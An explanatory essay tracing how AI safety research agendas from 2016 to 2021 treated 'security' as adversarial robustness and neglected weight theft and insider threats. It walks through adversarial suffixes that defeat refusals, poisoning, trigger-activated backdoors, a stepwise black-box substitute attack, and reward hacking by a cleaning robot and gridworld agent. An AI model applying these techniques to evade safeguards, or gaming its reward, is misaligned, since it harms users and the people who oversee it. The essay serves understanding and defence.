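# "Security" as adversarial robustness in AI safety research agendas, 2016 to 2021

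## What do information security, adversarial robustness and weight theft each mean?

In writing about artificial intelligence, "security" can refer to how a model behaves when someone feeds it hostile inputs or corrupts its training data. It can also refer to whether the company that holds the model can stop a thief from breaking into its computers and copying the model, or an employee from sabotaging it. Between 2016 and 2021, researchers at Google Brain, DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities published influential lists of technical problems in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. The researchers mostly used "security" for hostile inputs and corrupted data, or filed those attacks under "robustness", and wrote almost nothing about theft of the model or intrusion into the laboratory.

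### A model and its weights

A trained model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers that no person chose. Programmers fix the architecture, the arrangement of arithmetic steps that turns an input into an output, and leave the numbers in it open. Training fills them in. The program runs on a great many examples, a second procedure measures how far each output falls from the desired one and adjusts the numbers slightly to shrink the error, and the cycle repeats until the error stops falling by much. The numbers at the end are the model's weights. In symbols,

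y = f(x; w)

where x is the input, y the output, f the architecture and w the weights, which in turn depend on the training data D. For a language model, x is a stretch of text and y is a set of probabilities for the next word or piece of a word.

A model's weights are stored in files, and a copy of those files works just like the original. RAND (2024), a US research organisation that studied how to protect weights, lists only two other things a thief would need: computing power to run the model, and its architecture, which is small enough for an engineer to memorise and which a thief might be able to infer from the structure of the weights. Running a model costs far less than training one. RAND's figures, now dated, are a reported 78 million dollars to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly 200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to process about 750 words. The owner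 also cannot recall a copy. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

Anyone who has a model's weights and suitable hardware can run it without going through its developer. In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for developers, wanted to analyse a log of more than 17,000 recorded events after an intrusion. According to The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent*, a commercial provider's model blocked the queries because its safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then used GLM 5.2, whose weights the Chinese firm Zhipu AI had released, on Hugging Face's own machines. The model did not refuse the queries, and the staff sent no data to anyone else. Zhipu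 released these weights on purpose, but a stolen copy of a model would run just as well, and the thief would decide which safeguards to keep.

Permission to query a model gives someone much less power than a copy of its weights. In 2025 an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, exposed a private access key in a code repository. KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025) reported that for about two months anyone who found the key could have queried at least 60 private models, some apparently adapted to data from SpaceX and Tesla. The leak was serious, but a company can cancel a key, and the key doesn't give the person who finds it the models' files.

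Weight theft means copying a model's weights without permission, by intrusion, insider access or compromise of a supplier. Lab compromise is a broader term for an attacker gaining access to a developer's people, computers or premises to steal, spy or sabotage.

### Security of information, robustness of a model

Information security means protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data and systems against deliberate attack. Under the definitions that Congress adopted in 2014, now in the U.S. Code's *§ 3552. Definitions*, confidentiality means preserving authorised limits on who may see information or pass it on. Integrity means guarding information against improper modification or destruction, and availability means timely and reliable access to it. A model's weights are also information. An outsider who reads the weight files breaks their confidentiality, someone who alters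 them breaks their integrity, and someone who takes down the servers that answer customers breaks the availability of the service.

One property can fail while another holds. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, which is a loss of confidentiality. It had found no evidence of tampering with its public models, so their integrity seemed intact.

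Because no defender can guard against every attacker, security specialists start from a threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology published by the US standards institute NIST, sorts attacks on models by these criteria.

Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers' goals by the three security properties, but they write "privacy" where most security specialists would write "confidentiality", and they include under it leaks of a model's weights as well as its training data. Attacks are also classified by what the attacker knows. Usually, a white-box attacker knows the model's weights, while a black-box attacker can only query the model. Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attacker as also knowing the training data, and they call the range of cases in between "gray-box". They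 describe white-box attacks as a way to test a system against the worst case, and black-box attacks as the most practical. An attacker's capabilities can range from sending queries, through altering inputs or part of the training data, to changing the source code or the weights.

Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps behaving correctly on inputs chosen by an attacker. (Vassilev and colleagues use "robustness" more loosely, to include resistance to poisoning and privacy attacks.) Machine-learning researchers also call its study "security", a usage that dates from work on spam and malware filters. Robustness is a property of the function f with a given w, and a researcher can measure it on a laptop by trying inputs. The confidentiality of w depends on who has passwords, which machines can read the files and whether anyone watches the network. Neither property guarantees the other,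 so even a perfectly robust model can be stolen.

### Six attacks on one company

Suppose a company trains a language model, keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access over the internet. Six people want to harm the company.

An adversarial example is an input altered or built on purpose to make a model err. For instance, a customer might type a request that the model ought to refuse and append a string of characters, found through much trial and error, that defeats the refusal. The customer changes only the input, x. Older cases come from computer vision, where small alterations made a classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

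Another attacker, without contacting the company, publishes web pages that its data collectors are likely to gather. The pages repeat a false claim that she wants the model to make. This is poisoning, which means corrupting the training data, D, so that the trained model misbehaves.

The next works for a supplier whose ready-made model the company builds on. He has trained the model to write insecure code when a request contains a rare phrase, and to behave normally otherwise. Ordinary tests are unlikely to contain the phrase, so the model passes them. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour like this one, planted during training or in the weights and set off by a chosen trigger. Attackers can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data or tampering with the training code, so the boundary between poisoning and backdoors is blurry.

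Model extraction means approximating or recovering a model from its answers to queries, without breaking into any computer. For example, a competitor could open many accounts, send millions of queries and train its own model on the answers. When one model learns from another's outputs, this is called distillation. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused China-based companies of using distillation against American models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that the accusation covered six companies and that the targets were Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

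In weight theft, an intruder copies the files that hold a model's weights, for example by using an engineer's credentials or going through a cloud supplier to reach a machine that can read them. Something close to this seems to have happened in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, which runs openly available models for other businesses. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reported that attackers used a third-party cloud provider to reach the firm's development machines, where they accessed datasets and other AI-related data. Inc. Russia and Seyfferth (2026), in *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen*, both listed model weights among the exposed data. The example is weaker than it sounds because Fireworks doesn't develop leading models and anyone can download an open model's weights, so the damage depends on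 whether the files held customers' private versions.

The sixth attacker is an employee who is authorized to change the training code. She could insert a fault that ruins weeks of work, delete saved copies of the weights, or swap an altered set into the live service. The best-known recent insider case involves alleged spying, not sabotage. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. His lawyer noted in Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* that the charge falls under a recording statute and doesn't allege theft of trade secrets. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* is more relevant to the years before 2022. Five people familiar with the matter said in it that some staff had raised concerns about the company's security practices even before it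 launched ChatGPT. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states.

| Attack | Asset hit | Property that fails | Where the remedy lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial input | The model's answers | Integrity | The model: train it to resist, screen its inputs |
| Poisoned training data | The data, and through them the weights | Integrity | Mostly the model: filter the data, change the training method |
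| Planted backdoor | The weights | Integrity | The model: search for triggers, retrain; also the organisation's checks on suppliers and staff |
| Extraction by queries | The model's abilities | Confidentiality | In between: query limits, checks on accounts |
| Theft of the weights by an intruder | The weight files | Confidentiality | The organisation: access control, monitoring, fewer ways to copy |
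| Sabotage by an insider | Weights, code or the running service | Integrity, availability | The organisation: review of changes, logs, backups, limited rights |

"Integrity" in the top row does not quite match Congress's definition. When the customer's odd string gets past the refusal, the model misbehaves, but nobody has improperly modified any stored information, and the weights are unchanged. Vassilev and colleagues use the word more broadly, counting as an integrity violation any attack that makes a system perform against its intended objectives. For generative models they also add a goal of "misuse", getting round the owner's restrictions, which arguably describes this customer better.

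"The model" in the last column doesn't mean that anyone has a cure. Vassilev and colleagues point out that defences against attacks on models are mostly empirical and lack the kind of proofs that cryptography can offer. To prevent extraction, they say, companies can limit queries and look for suspicious ones, but a determined and well-funded attacker can get round both measures. RAND was somewhat more hopeful about theft. Weights that fill terabytes are hard to move unnoticed, and most staff and services need to use them but not to read them directly, so a company can put them behind interfaces that resist copying.

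Weight theft also makes adversarial attacks easier. Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker who knows a model's weights and architecture can mount the stronger attacks typical of the white-box setting. An intruder who copies the weights can hand them to the customer with the odd string, who no longer needs to guess. Training the model to resist hostile inputs, however, does not make its files harder to copy. Vassilev and colleagues deliberately leave attacks on the platforms that run AI systems to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies, which is reasonable as long as someone is working on those attacks.

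### What a list of problems leaves out

A technical AI safety agenda is a published list of research problems that its authors think the field should work on. Its categories matter because newcomers choosing projects and funders deciding what to fund can use them to judge what counts as AI safety, even though people still disagree about where AI safety ends and AI security begins.

Calling adversarial inputs, poisoning and backdoors "security" may have drawn attention away from weight theft and insider threats. A reader who saw hostile inputs discussed under a security heading in an agenda might well have assumed that the agenda covered security as a whole. But theft could have been left out for other reasons, for instance because it was considered a job for the company's security staff, or because few models at the time seemed worth stealing. In that case, a better word would have changed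 little.

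## How did attacks on model inputs and training data come to be called security?

The usage began with spam filters and intrusion detectors, which people install to keep attackers out. An intrusion detector watches network traffic for signs of a break-in. Experts used to write its rules by hand, but such rules often miss new kinds of intrusion, as *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) explained. Researchers had therefore begun to train detectors on examples of normal and hostile traffic.

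A trained detector is both a security device and a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes. If it classifies a hostile message as harmless, the message gets through. An attacker who can cause that mistake at will has beaten the defence without guessing a password, so it was natural to call this a security problem.

Barreno and colleagues at Berkeley used "attack" only for acts aimed at the learning system and "intrusion" for acts aimed at a computer, though they noted that many researchers used "attack" for both. Their list of attacks left out breaking into a computer because that was what the classifier was there to detect.

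Others had studied hostile data before them. They cited a theorem by Kearns and Li that an attacker must in general control less than ε/(1 + ε) of the training examples for a learner to keep its error rate at or below ε. When ε is 10 per cent, that limit is about 9 per cent. They also described a 2004 talk by John Graham-Cumming, who trained a second spam filter on feedback from the first and used it to find words that would get spam past the first.

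### The Berkeley taxonomy

The 2006 paper sorted attacks along three axes, and Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, illustrated them with spam.

The first axis, influence, separates causative attacks, which change the training data, from exploratory attacks, which leave training alone and exploit mistakes the filter already makes. Suppose a spammer plans to send the line "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and knows that the filter retrains on incoming mail. In a causative attack, she first sends innocent messages such as "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only counts single words can hardly tell the two apart, so it learns to let her advertisement through. In an exploratory attack, she might instead swap suspicious words for rarer synonyms.

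The second axis is the property the attacker violates. In an integrity attack, hostile input passes as harmless, as the watch advertisement does. In an availability attack, the filter makes so many errors that it becomes useless. The attacker might send junk mail full of ordinary words, so that the retrained filter associates those words with spam and blocks normal mail.

The third axis is specificity. An attack is targeted if, for example, a dishonest trader wants the filter to block one email to a competitor. It is indiscriminate if a spammer wants the filter to block most of the victim's mail so that the victim switches it off. Two options on each axis give eight classes of attack, although Barreno and colleagues regarded the axes, especially specificity, as continuous.

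The group tried some of these attacks on SpamBayes, a real spam filter. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) summarised the results in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a title NIST later used too. In a "dictionary attack", the attacker sends emails containing a large vocabulary, up to 90,000 words in one version, to a filter that starts with 10,000 training messages. In a "focused attack", the attacker guesses about half the words of one email that she wants blocked. Both worked well even when the attack emails made up a small percentage of the training set.

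The 2006 paper also tried to measure security in terms of the attacker's effort. Its example is a very simple detector, which draws a sphere around the average of past data and treats anything outside as suspicious. The detector retrains on whatever it accepts, so an attacker can place points at the edge of the sphere and drag the centre towards a point that she wants it to accept. If N normal points hold the sphere in place at the start and she wants to move it by D times its radius, she needs at least

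N(e^D − 1)

points of her own. With 1,000 normal points, moving the sphere by one radius takes at least 1,718 attack points, and moving it by two takes at least 6,389. The calculation gives the attacker full knowledge of the detector, so the bound doesn't depend on keeping anything secret.

### Where confidentiality went

The Berkeley taxonomy used only two of the three properties of information security, integrity and availability, and left out confidentiality. In the 2010 version, integrity means keeping attackers away from the system's assets, and availability means keeping them from disrupting normal operation. In the examples, the assets are mostly the computers and inboxes that the classifier protects, and the classifier itself is rarely a target for theft.

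Secrecy appears in both papers, mainly as a defence. An attacker who knows the classifier's boundary between good and bad inputs can choose an input that falls on the good side, so the 2006 paper listed "information hiding" as a remedy for exploratory attacks. Barreno and colleagues doubted how much it would help, because an attacker can often guess what the training data look like and can probe the system with test messages. They also remarked that the boundary itself might contain sensitive information, or that the method of constructing it might be secret. As far as I can tell, those few lines are the closest the early taxonomy came to treating a model as worth stealing.

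Huang and colleagues added privacy as a third kind of violation and acknowledged that the 2006 taxonomy had not captured it. By their definition, an attacker violates privacy by obtaining information from the learner that compromises the secrecy or privacy of the system's users. Confidentiality thus returned as protection for the people whose data had trained the model, and the attacker still worked through the model's responses. The scheme had no obvious place for an intruder who copied the filter's files. That omission was sensible at the time, since a stolen spam filter would mainly have helped a spammer test messages against it, and anyone could already do that with a public filter.

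### The same weakness in neural networks

The researchers who found adversarial examples in deep neural networks, models with many layers of arithmetic between input and output, were working on a different question. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wanted to know how networks that perform so well on new images represent what they have learned. They took an image x that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would produce it:

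minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r still in the valid range.

Solving this exactly is hard, so the researchers used an approximate search. For every network and image they tried, it found a change that people could barely see. In one set, a well-known image classifier labelled every altered photograph an ostrich. Random noise did much less damage. Even when handwritten digits were so noisy that people could hardly read them, a classifier still got about half right.

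The altered images also fooled networks other than the one they were built for. Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 digit images into two halves and trained separate networks on each. Images designed to fool a network trained on the first half caused a 5.9 per cent error rate in a network trained on the second. Enlarging the changes somewhat raised the rate to 43 per cent, while random noise of the same size caused a rate of 2.7 per cent.

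Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that starts with the simplest possible classifier. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most ε. To raise the score as much as possible, she adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. Every input then pushes the score the same way, by ε times the size of its weight, and the total shift is

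ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.1 and an ε of 0.01, the score moves by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.0, although no single input has moved by more than 0.01. With ten inputs the shift would be only 0.01. The limit on each change stays fixed while the combined effect grows with the number of inputs, and images have a great many inputs.

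A shift of 1.0 can easily change the classification. If a positive score means "cat" and an image scores 0.5, an attacker who reverses the sign of every change lowers the score to −0.5. In logistic regression, which turns scores into probabilities, the probability of "cat" falls from 62 to 38 per cent. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight has size 0.1 and the signs of the changes are random, the score typically moves by about 0.03, roughly a thirtieth of the attacker's shift.

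Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that their designers make them behave in nearly linear ways because such networks are easier to train. They therefore treated the network as linear near a given image and applied the same trick:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(w, x, y))

Here η is the change to the image and J measures how wrong the network's answer is when the correct label is y. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows which direction of change in each pixel makes the answer worse, and the attacker moves every pixel by ε in that direction. This attack, called the fast gradient sign method, requires the network's weights, which the researchers had because they were attacking their own networks.

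On handwritten digits with an ε of 0.25, the method produced a 99.9 per cent error rate in a simple linear-style classifier and 89.4 per cent in a deeper network. The deeper network was on average 97.6 per cent confident in its wrong answers. The digits are essentially black and white, so people can still read them after a change of 0.25 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

Under the linear account, an image built to fool one network also fools another because networks trained for the same task learn similar weights, so changing the image in the same direction misleads both. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues compared mistakes on images that a deep network and a simpler model both misclassified. A linear-style model chose the same wrong digit as the deep network 84.6 per cent of the time, and a strongly non-linear one did so 54.3 per cent of the time. They accepted that linearity did not explain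 every shared mistake.

Two years later, *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as "currently generally accepted". But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the path from an image to its adversarial version crossed many separate linear pieces of the network. Directions from the fast gradient sign method even tended to cross more pieces than random directions did. This seriously undermines the assumption that the network is close to linear around the image. The arithmetic for a truly linear model still holds, and the attack works whether or not the explanation is right.

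Neither of these founding papers cites any work on spam filters, intrusion detection or computer security. Both treat adversarial examples mostly as evidence that networks have not learned what their test scores suggest. In both, "adversarial" describes how an input was built and does not imply an attacker with a motive.

### An attacker who sees only the labels

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), by Papernot, Jha and colleagues, combined the two lines of work. Papernot and McDaniel were at Pennsylvania State University, another author was at the US Army Research Laboratory, and Goodfellow had done his part at Google before moving to OpenAI. The paper cited earlier work from both the security and machine-learning communities, set out a threat model, and described a wrong answer as a failure of "output integrity".

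Their black-box attacker has none of the training data either, and sees only the label that comes back for each input. The attack goes like this:

1. She collects a few typical inputs, such as 150 images of digits, and asks the target to label them.
2. She trains her own substitute network on the answers.
3. She uses the substitute to work out which changes to each image affect its output most, makes new images by moving a small step in those directions, and asks the target to label these too. The collection doubles, and she trains again.
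4. After six rounds, she applies the fast gradient sign method to the substitute, whose weights she knows, and sends the resulting images to the target.

The researchers tested this on a digit classifier they had trained through MetaMind, an online service that hid the model's internals. The substitute was only 81.2 per cent accurate, against 94.97 per cent for the target, but it only needed decision boundaries similar to the target's. With an ε of 0.3, the target misclassified 84.24 per cent of the altered images. When the researchers started instead with 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, the target misclassified 78.72 per cent.

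These figures include the roughly 5 per cent of digits that the target would have misclassified without any alteration, and digits are an easy case. A traffic-sign classifier that the team trained on its own machine misclassified between 64 and 69 per cent of the altered images at the same ε. The attack also worked on models hosted by Amazon and Google, which misclassified 96.19 and 88.94 per cent of the altered inputs respectively. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) reported in *Transferability in Machine Learning* that 800 queries were enough. In later rounds they expanded only a random sample of the images, so the collection stopped doubling and they needed fewer queries.

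By this point the meaning of "integrity" had broadened. For the Berkeley group, an integrity failure meant that a system designed to keep out something hostile had let it through. Papernot and colleagues used the same word for the mistakes of a digit classifier, which is not designed to keep anything out. Under this broader meaning, any wrong answer that an attacker causes is a security failure, so any model can have a security problem, whatever its purpose.

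The paper did mention that earlier methods suited strong adversaries "capable of gaining insider knowledge of the targeted ML model", knowledge that the new attack made unnecessary. A reader could fairly conclude that secret weights give little protection against adversarial inputs, but not that their secrecy matters little in general. The substitute model was a rough imitation of the target, but the attacker used it only to find adversarial inputs.

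### Poisoning as a problem within a problem

Research on training-data attacks stayed closer to its origins in security. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* used the Berkeley distinction between causative and exploratory attacks. In *Some Submodular Data-Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learners*, Mei and Zhu (2015) credited the security community with having long recognised the threat, and treated "data poisoning" and "causative attack" as synonyms.

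A poisoner cannot set the model's weights directly. She can choose some data, but the learning algorithm then decides what to make of them, so she has to predict the result of training before she knows which data to plant. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, described this as a bilevel optimisation, one optimisation problem inside another. In the general form that Zhu (2015) presented in *Machine Teaching*, with w for the weights, it is

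minimise R(w) + λE(D) over D, subject to w = A(D)

D is the training data and A is the learning algorithm. In the inner problem, w = A(D), the victim trains a model w in the normal way on whatever data the attacker picks. R(w) measures how far that model is from the one the attacker wants. E(D) is the effort she puts into the data, and λ sets how much she cares about effort. A spammer might accept a slightly less helpful filter if she could get it with a hundred planted emails instead of ten thousand.

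Solving this by brute force would require the attacker to retrain the model for every dataset she considers. Mei and Zhu found a shortcut for learners whose training problem has a well-behaved solution. At the end of training, the weights satisfy equations called the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, which tie the weights to the data. The attacker can therefore calculate how a small change in the data would move the weights, and improve her data step by step. Mei and Zhu demonstrated the method on support vector machines, logistic regression and linear regression, which are all much simpler than deep networks.

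The formula doesn't require D to be malicious. Zhu presented it as a theory of teaching, in which a teacher picks the examples that best lead a pupil to the right answer. A publication list on his *Machine Teaching* page includes a 2016 workshop paper that used the same idea to repair faulty training data. It also includes Mei and Zhu's 2015 paper *The security of latent Dirichlet allocation*, about how an attacker might manipulate a program that finds topics in a collection of documents. That program doesn't protect anything either, so in work on training data, too, "security" had come to mean a model's resistance to manipulation.

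### How the vocabulary reached Google and OpenAI

Ian Goodfellow is the clearest personal link. The papers list him at the University of Montreal in 2013, at Google in 2014 and at OpenAI in 2016. Google researchers had studied adversarial examples before he joined, since Szegedy and two of his co-authors on the 2013 paper already worked there. Goodfellow's work with Papernot and McDaniel added the language of attackers, threat models and integrity.

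Publication venues show the same convergence. The Berkeley group presented its taxonomy in 2006 at ASIACCS, a computer security conference, and *Practical Black-Box Attacks* appeared there in 2017. Mei and Zhu presented their poisoning work at AAAI, a general AI conference, and listed "security" as a keyword. Software also helped spread the vocabulary. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) documents a shared toolkit whose "attacks" module let researchers run the fast gradient sign method with a single command.

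Shared authors and conferences show that people at Google and OpenAI knew this vocabulary by 2016, but not that the safety agendas' writers learned it from Goodfellow or that it shaped what they included. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), with authors at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, expressed support for work on security in its introduction but treated it as a separate concern and focused on accidents.

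## What did the agendas of 2016 to 2021 put under security?

Amodei and colleagues' 2016 agenda is about accidents, by which Amodei and colleagues meant harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that comes from poor design. Their running example is a robot that cleans offices, and each of their five problems is a way for it to do damage without anyone wanting it to:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
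- Reward hacking: it earns reward for seeing no mess, so it covers the mess up.
- Scalable oversight: it can't ask people about every object it finds, so it may throw away someone's phone along with the sweet wrappers.
- Safe exploration: it experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- Distributional shift: it learned to clean offices, and the same habits are dangerous on a factory floor.

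None of these cases involves an attack on the robot. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentions security in its introduction as one of several concerns about AI, alongside privacy, fairness and military use, and the only work it cites there for security is the black-box attack paper by Papernot and colleagues.

### One question and six references

Near its end, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) lists six "related problems" that Amodei and colleagues considered urgent but outside the paper's scope: privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy. Each gets a question and some references. The question for security is "What can a malicious adversary do to a ML system?"

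The footnote to that question defines security as concerning "attacks against a legitimate ML system by an adversary", such as a criminal who tries to fool a face recognition system. It distinguishes this from abuse, which concerns attacks by a system that the adversary controls, such as a "smart hacker" program that a criminal trains to break into a website. Taken literally, the question also covers theft, since an adversary can steal a machine-learning system, but the footnote suggests a narrower meaning.

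Weight theft doesn't fit this distinction well, because it starts as an attack on a legitimate system and ends with the adversary in control of one. The criminal in the footnote has to train his own hacking program, whereas a thief would take a model that somebody else had trained. The footnote doesn't exclude that case, but nothing in it suggests that the authors had it in mind.

The six references make the intended meaning clearer. Three concern corrupted data. Two of these are the 2015 papers by Mei and Zhu, one on choosing which training examples to plant and the other on manipulating a program that finds topics in documents. The third, *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016), by Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, deals with crowdsourcing when some of the workers who rate items are dishonest or careless. Steinhardt also co-wrote the agenda.

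Two more of the six concern inputs to a trained model. One is the paper by Papernot and colleagues already mentioned. The other, *Deep neural networks are easily fooled* (2015), by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, is about images that mean nothing to a person but that a network classifies with high confidence. The last of the six, the 2010 survey by Barreno and colleagues, covers attacks on both training data and inputs.

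None of the six is about an intruder who copies a model's files. The closest thing to a copied model is probably the substitute network in Papernot and colleagues' attack.

The acknowledgements thank Ian Goodfellow and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-author of the 2013 paper on adversarial examples, for helpful discussions. So the authors were in touch with people who worked on such attacks, but the acknowledgements don't show who chose the references.

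The bibliography has two other security-related titles, *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) and *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014). Both deal mainly with what an AI system might itself do, such as escape from its test environment or tamper with its own goals. The closing survey of related fields also uses "security" in its ordinary engineering sense, when it mentions researchers who study the security and safety of machines such as aircraft.

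### Robustness without an attacker

Amodei and colleagues used the word "robustness" for the fifth of their accident problems, distributional shift. A model trains on data from one distribution, p₀, and must then work on data from another, p*. They wanted the model to usually do well on p* and to detect when it was doing badly. Their examples include a speech recogniser given noisy audio or unfamiliar accents, and a cleaning robot that has never encountered a pet and tries to wash one with soap.

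One of the remedies they reviewed shows how far this was from security. If the right answer for any given input stays the same and only the mix of inputs changes, a developer can estimate the model's performance in the new setting by giving each training example x the weight

p*(x) / p₀(x)

An accent that makes up 2 per cent of the training recordings but 20 per cent of the callers then counts ten times as much. The method works poorly when the two distributions are far apart, because a few rare examples get enormous weights and the estimate becomes unreliable. It suits changes that don't depend on how the model performs, but an attacker can create this situation deliberately by choosing inputs that almost never occur in the training data, so that p₀(x) is close to zero.

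In 2016, then, robustness was one of the five problems and involved no attacker, while security had an attacker and stood outside the five.

### DeepMind: adversaries as a test of robustness

A year later, DeepMind researchers moved the attacker into the robustness category in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). The paper introduces a set of small test environments for reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect reward. Each environment is a grid of at most ten by ten cells, and the agent can move up, down, left or right.

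Each environment in "AI Safety Gridworlds" has a reward function, R, which the agent sees while it learns, and a performance function, R*, which measures what the designers actually want and is hidden from the agent. Leike and colleagues call an environment a specification problem if R and R* differ. In one such environment, the agent earns reward for tomato plants that look watered, and it can put a bucket over its head so that they all look watered. If R and R* are the same, they call the environment a robustness problem. The agent then has the right goal, but something in the environment makes it hard to reach.

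"AI Safety Gridworlds" (2017) lists four robustness problems: self-modification, distributional shift, safe exploration and adversaries. It therefore puts adversaries in the same group as distributional shift, which it tests with a bridge over lava that moves by one cell between training and testing.

The environment for adversaries is called "friend or foe". In each episode, the agent starts in a green, white or red room with two boxes, one of which contains a reward. A friend chooses the box for the reward in the green room, a foe chooses it in the red room, and it is chosen at random in the white room. The friend and the foe both predict the agent's choice from its past choices. The friend puts the reward in the box that the agent is more likely to open, and the foe puts it in the other.

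Suppose the agent opens the left box with probability p, and that the friend and the foe have both learned p from experience. The agent's chance of finding the reward is

max(p, 1 − p) in the green room, and min(p, 1 − p) in the red room.

An agent that goes left 80 per cent of the time succeeds in 80 per cent of episodes with the friend and 20 per cent with the foe. With the friend, it should always pick the same box, which succeeds every time. Against the foe, it should choose at random, which gives the best possible success rate of one half. In the white room, it only needs to learn whether one box is more likely to hold the reward. Leike and colleagues trained the agent in each room separately but wanted a single algorithm that did well in all three.

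The friend-or-foe problem in *AI Safety Gridworlds* is game theory more than security. The foe observes the agent's past behaviour and moves a reward, but never touches the agent's program, and half of the stated problem is recognising a friend. The paper also cites Szegedy and colleagues and Goodfellow and colleagues on adversarial examples, which it presents as another line of research on hostile environments.

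The self-modification problem comes closer to an attack on the computer. Researchers usually assume that an agent and its environment are separate and affect each other only through observations and actions. Leike and colleagues pointed out that a real agent is a program on a computer that is part of the environment, so events in the environment can change the program. In their example, the agent can walk straight to a gold coin worth 50 points or stop on the way to drink a flask of whisky worth 5. The whisky changes a setting inside the agent that makes it act at random most of the time, so it takes much longer to reach the coin.

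An intruder with access to the machine could change the same setting, but in the gridworld the change always results from the agent's own actions, and the test is whether the agent can learn to avoid it. The researchers also listed safety problems they had left out because they were hard to turn into gridworlds, including interpretability, formal verification and scalable oversight, but they did not list theft or intrusion there either.

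DeepMind's next grouping was broader. In September 2018 its safety researchers started a blog with a post by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini, which Vika (2018) quoted in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*. Ortega and Maini kept specification and robustness and added assurance, which roughly means being able to understand and control a running system. They thought that the three areas "cover a sufficiently wide spectrum to provide a useful categorisation" of current and future research. Security is not one of the three. Placing weight theft under assurance, because a developer can't control a copy in someone else's hands, would stretch the term.

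### Security guarantees and bugs

*Towards Robust and Verified AI* (DeepMind, March 2019) includes two images that look nearly the same to a person, one of which a network classified as a race car with more than 99 per cent probability. The post compares such failures to software bugs. It defines a bug as "any behaviour that is inconsistent with the specification", where the specification is what the designers meant the system to do. Programmers have many ways to find bugs, from testing small pieces of code to formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program does what it should. These methods are hard to apply to a neural network, which may have hundreds of millions of weights and little visible structure.

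Treating the problem as a bug leaves little need for an attacker. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours introduced its interview with Pushmeet Kohli, a principal scientist at DeepMind, by comparing AI safety to building a bridge. Engineers don't leave it to a few specialists to keep a bridge standing, because staying up in a storm is central to the whole design. The "adversary" in the interview is mostly a testing device that searches for the inputs on which a system does worst, much as a bridge designer plans for the worst storm without assuming that anyone is attacking the bridge.

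Two years earlier, *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (2017), a post on the blog of the CleverHans attack library, had described much the same research as security. It said that developers of ordinary applications can test a model on naturally occurring inputs, but "verification of unusual inputs is necessary for security guarantees". Verification covers every input in some range, rather than only the examples that someone has thought to test. The post added that models were still so easy to break that testing them on unusual inputs was enough to expose their flaws, and that nobody yet knew how to verify them properly.

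A proof that no small change to an image can alter a network's answer would therefore have counted as a security guarantee on the CleverHans blog and, at DeepMind, as confirmation that a bug was absent. Researchers' choice of word seems to have depended more on their background than on any disagreement about the problem.

### A review that does equate the two

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018), a survey of research on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), is the clearest case of security defined as robustness. AGI is a hypothetical AI system at least as intelligent as people across a wide variety of tasks. Everitt, Lea and Hutter were all at the Australian National University, and Everitt had also worked on the gridworlds.

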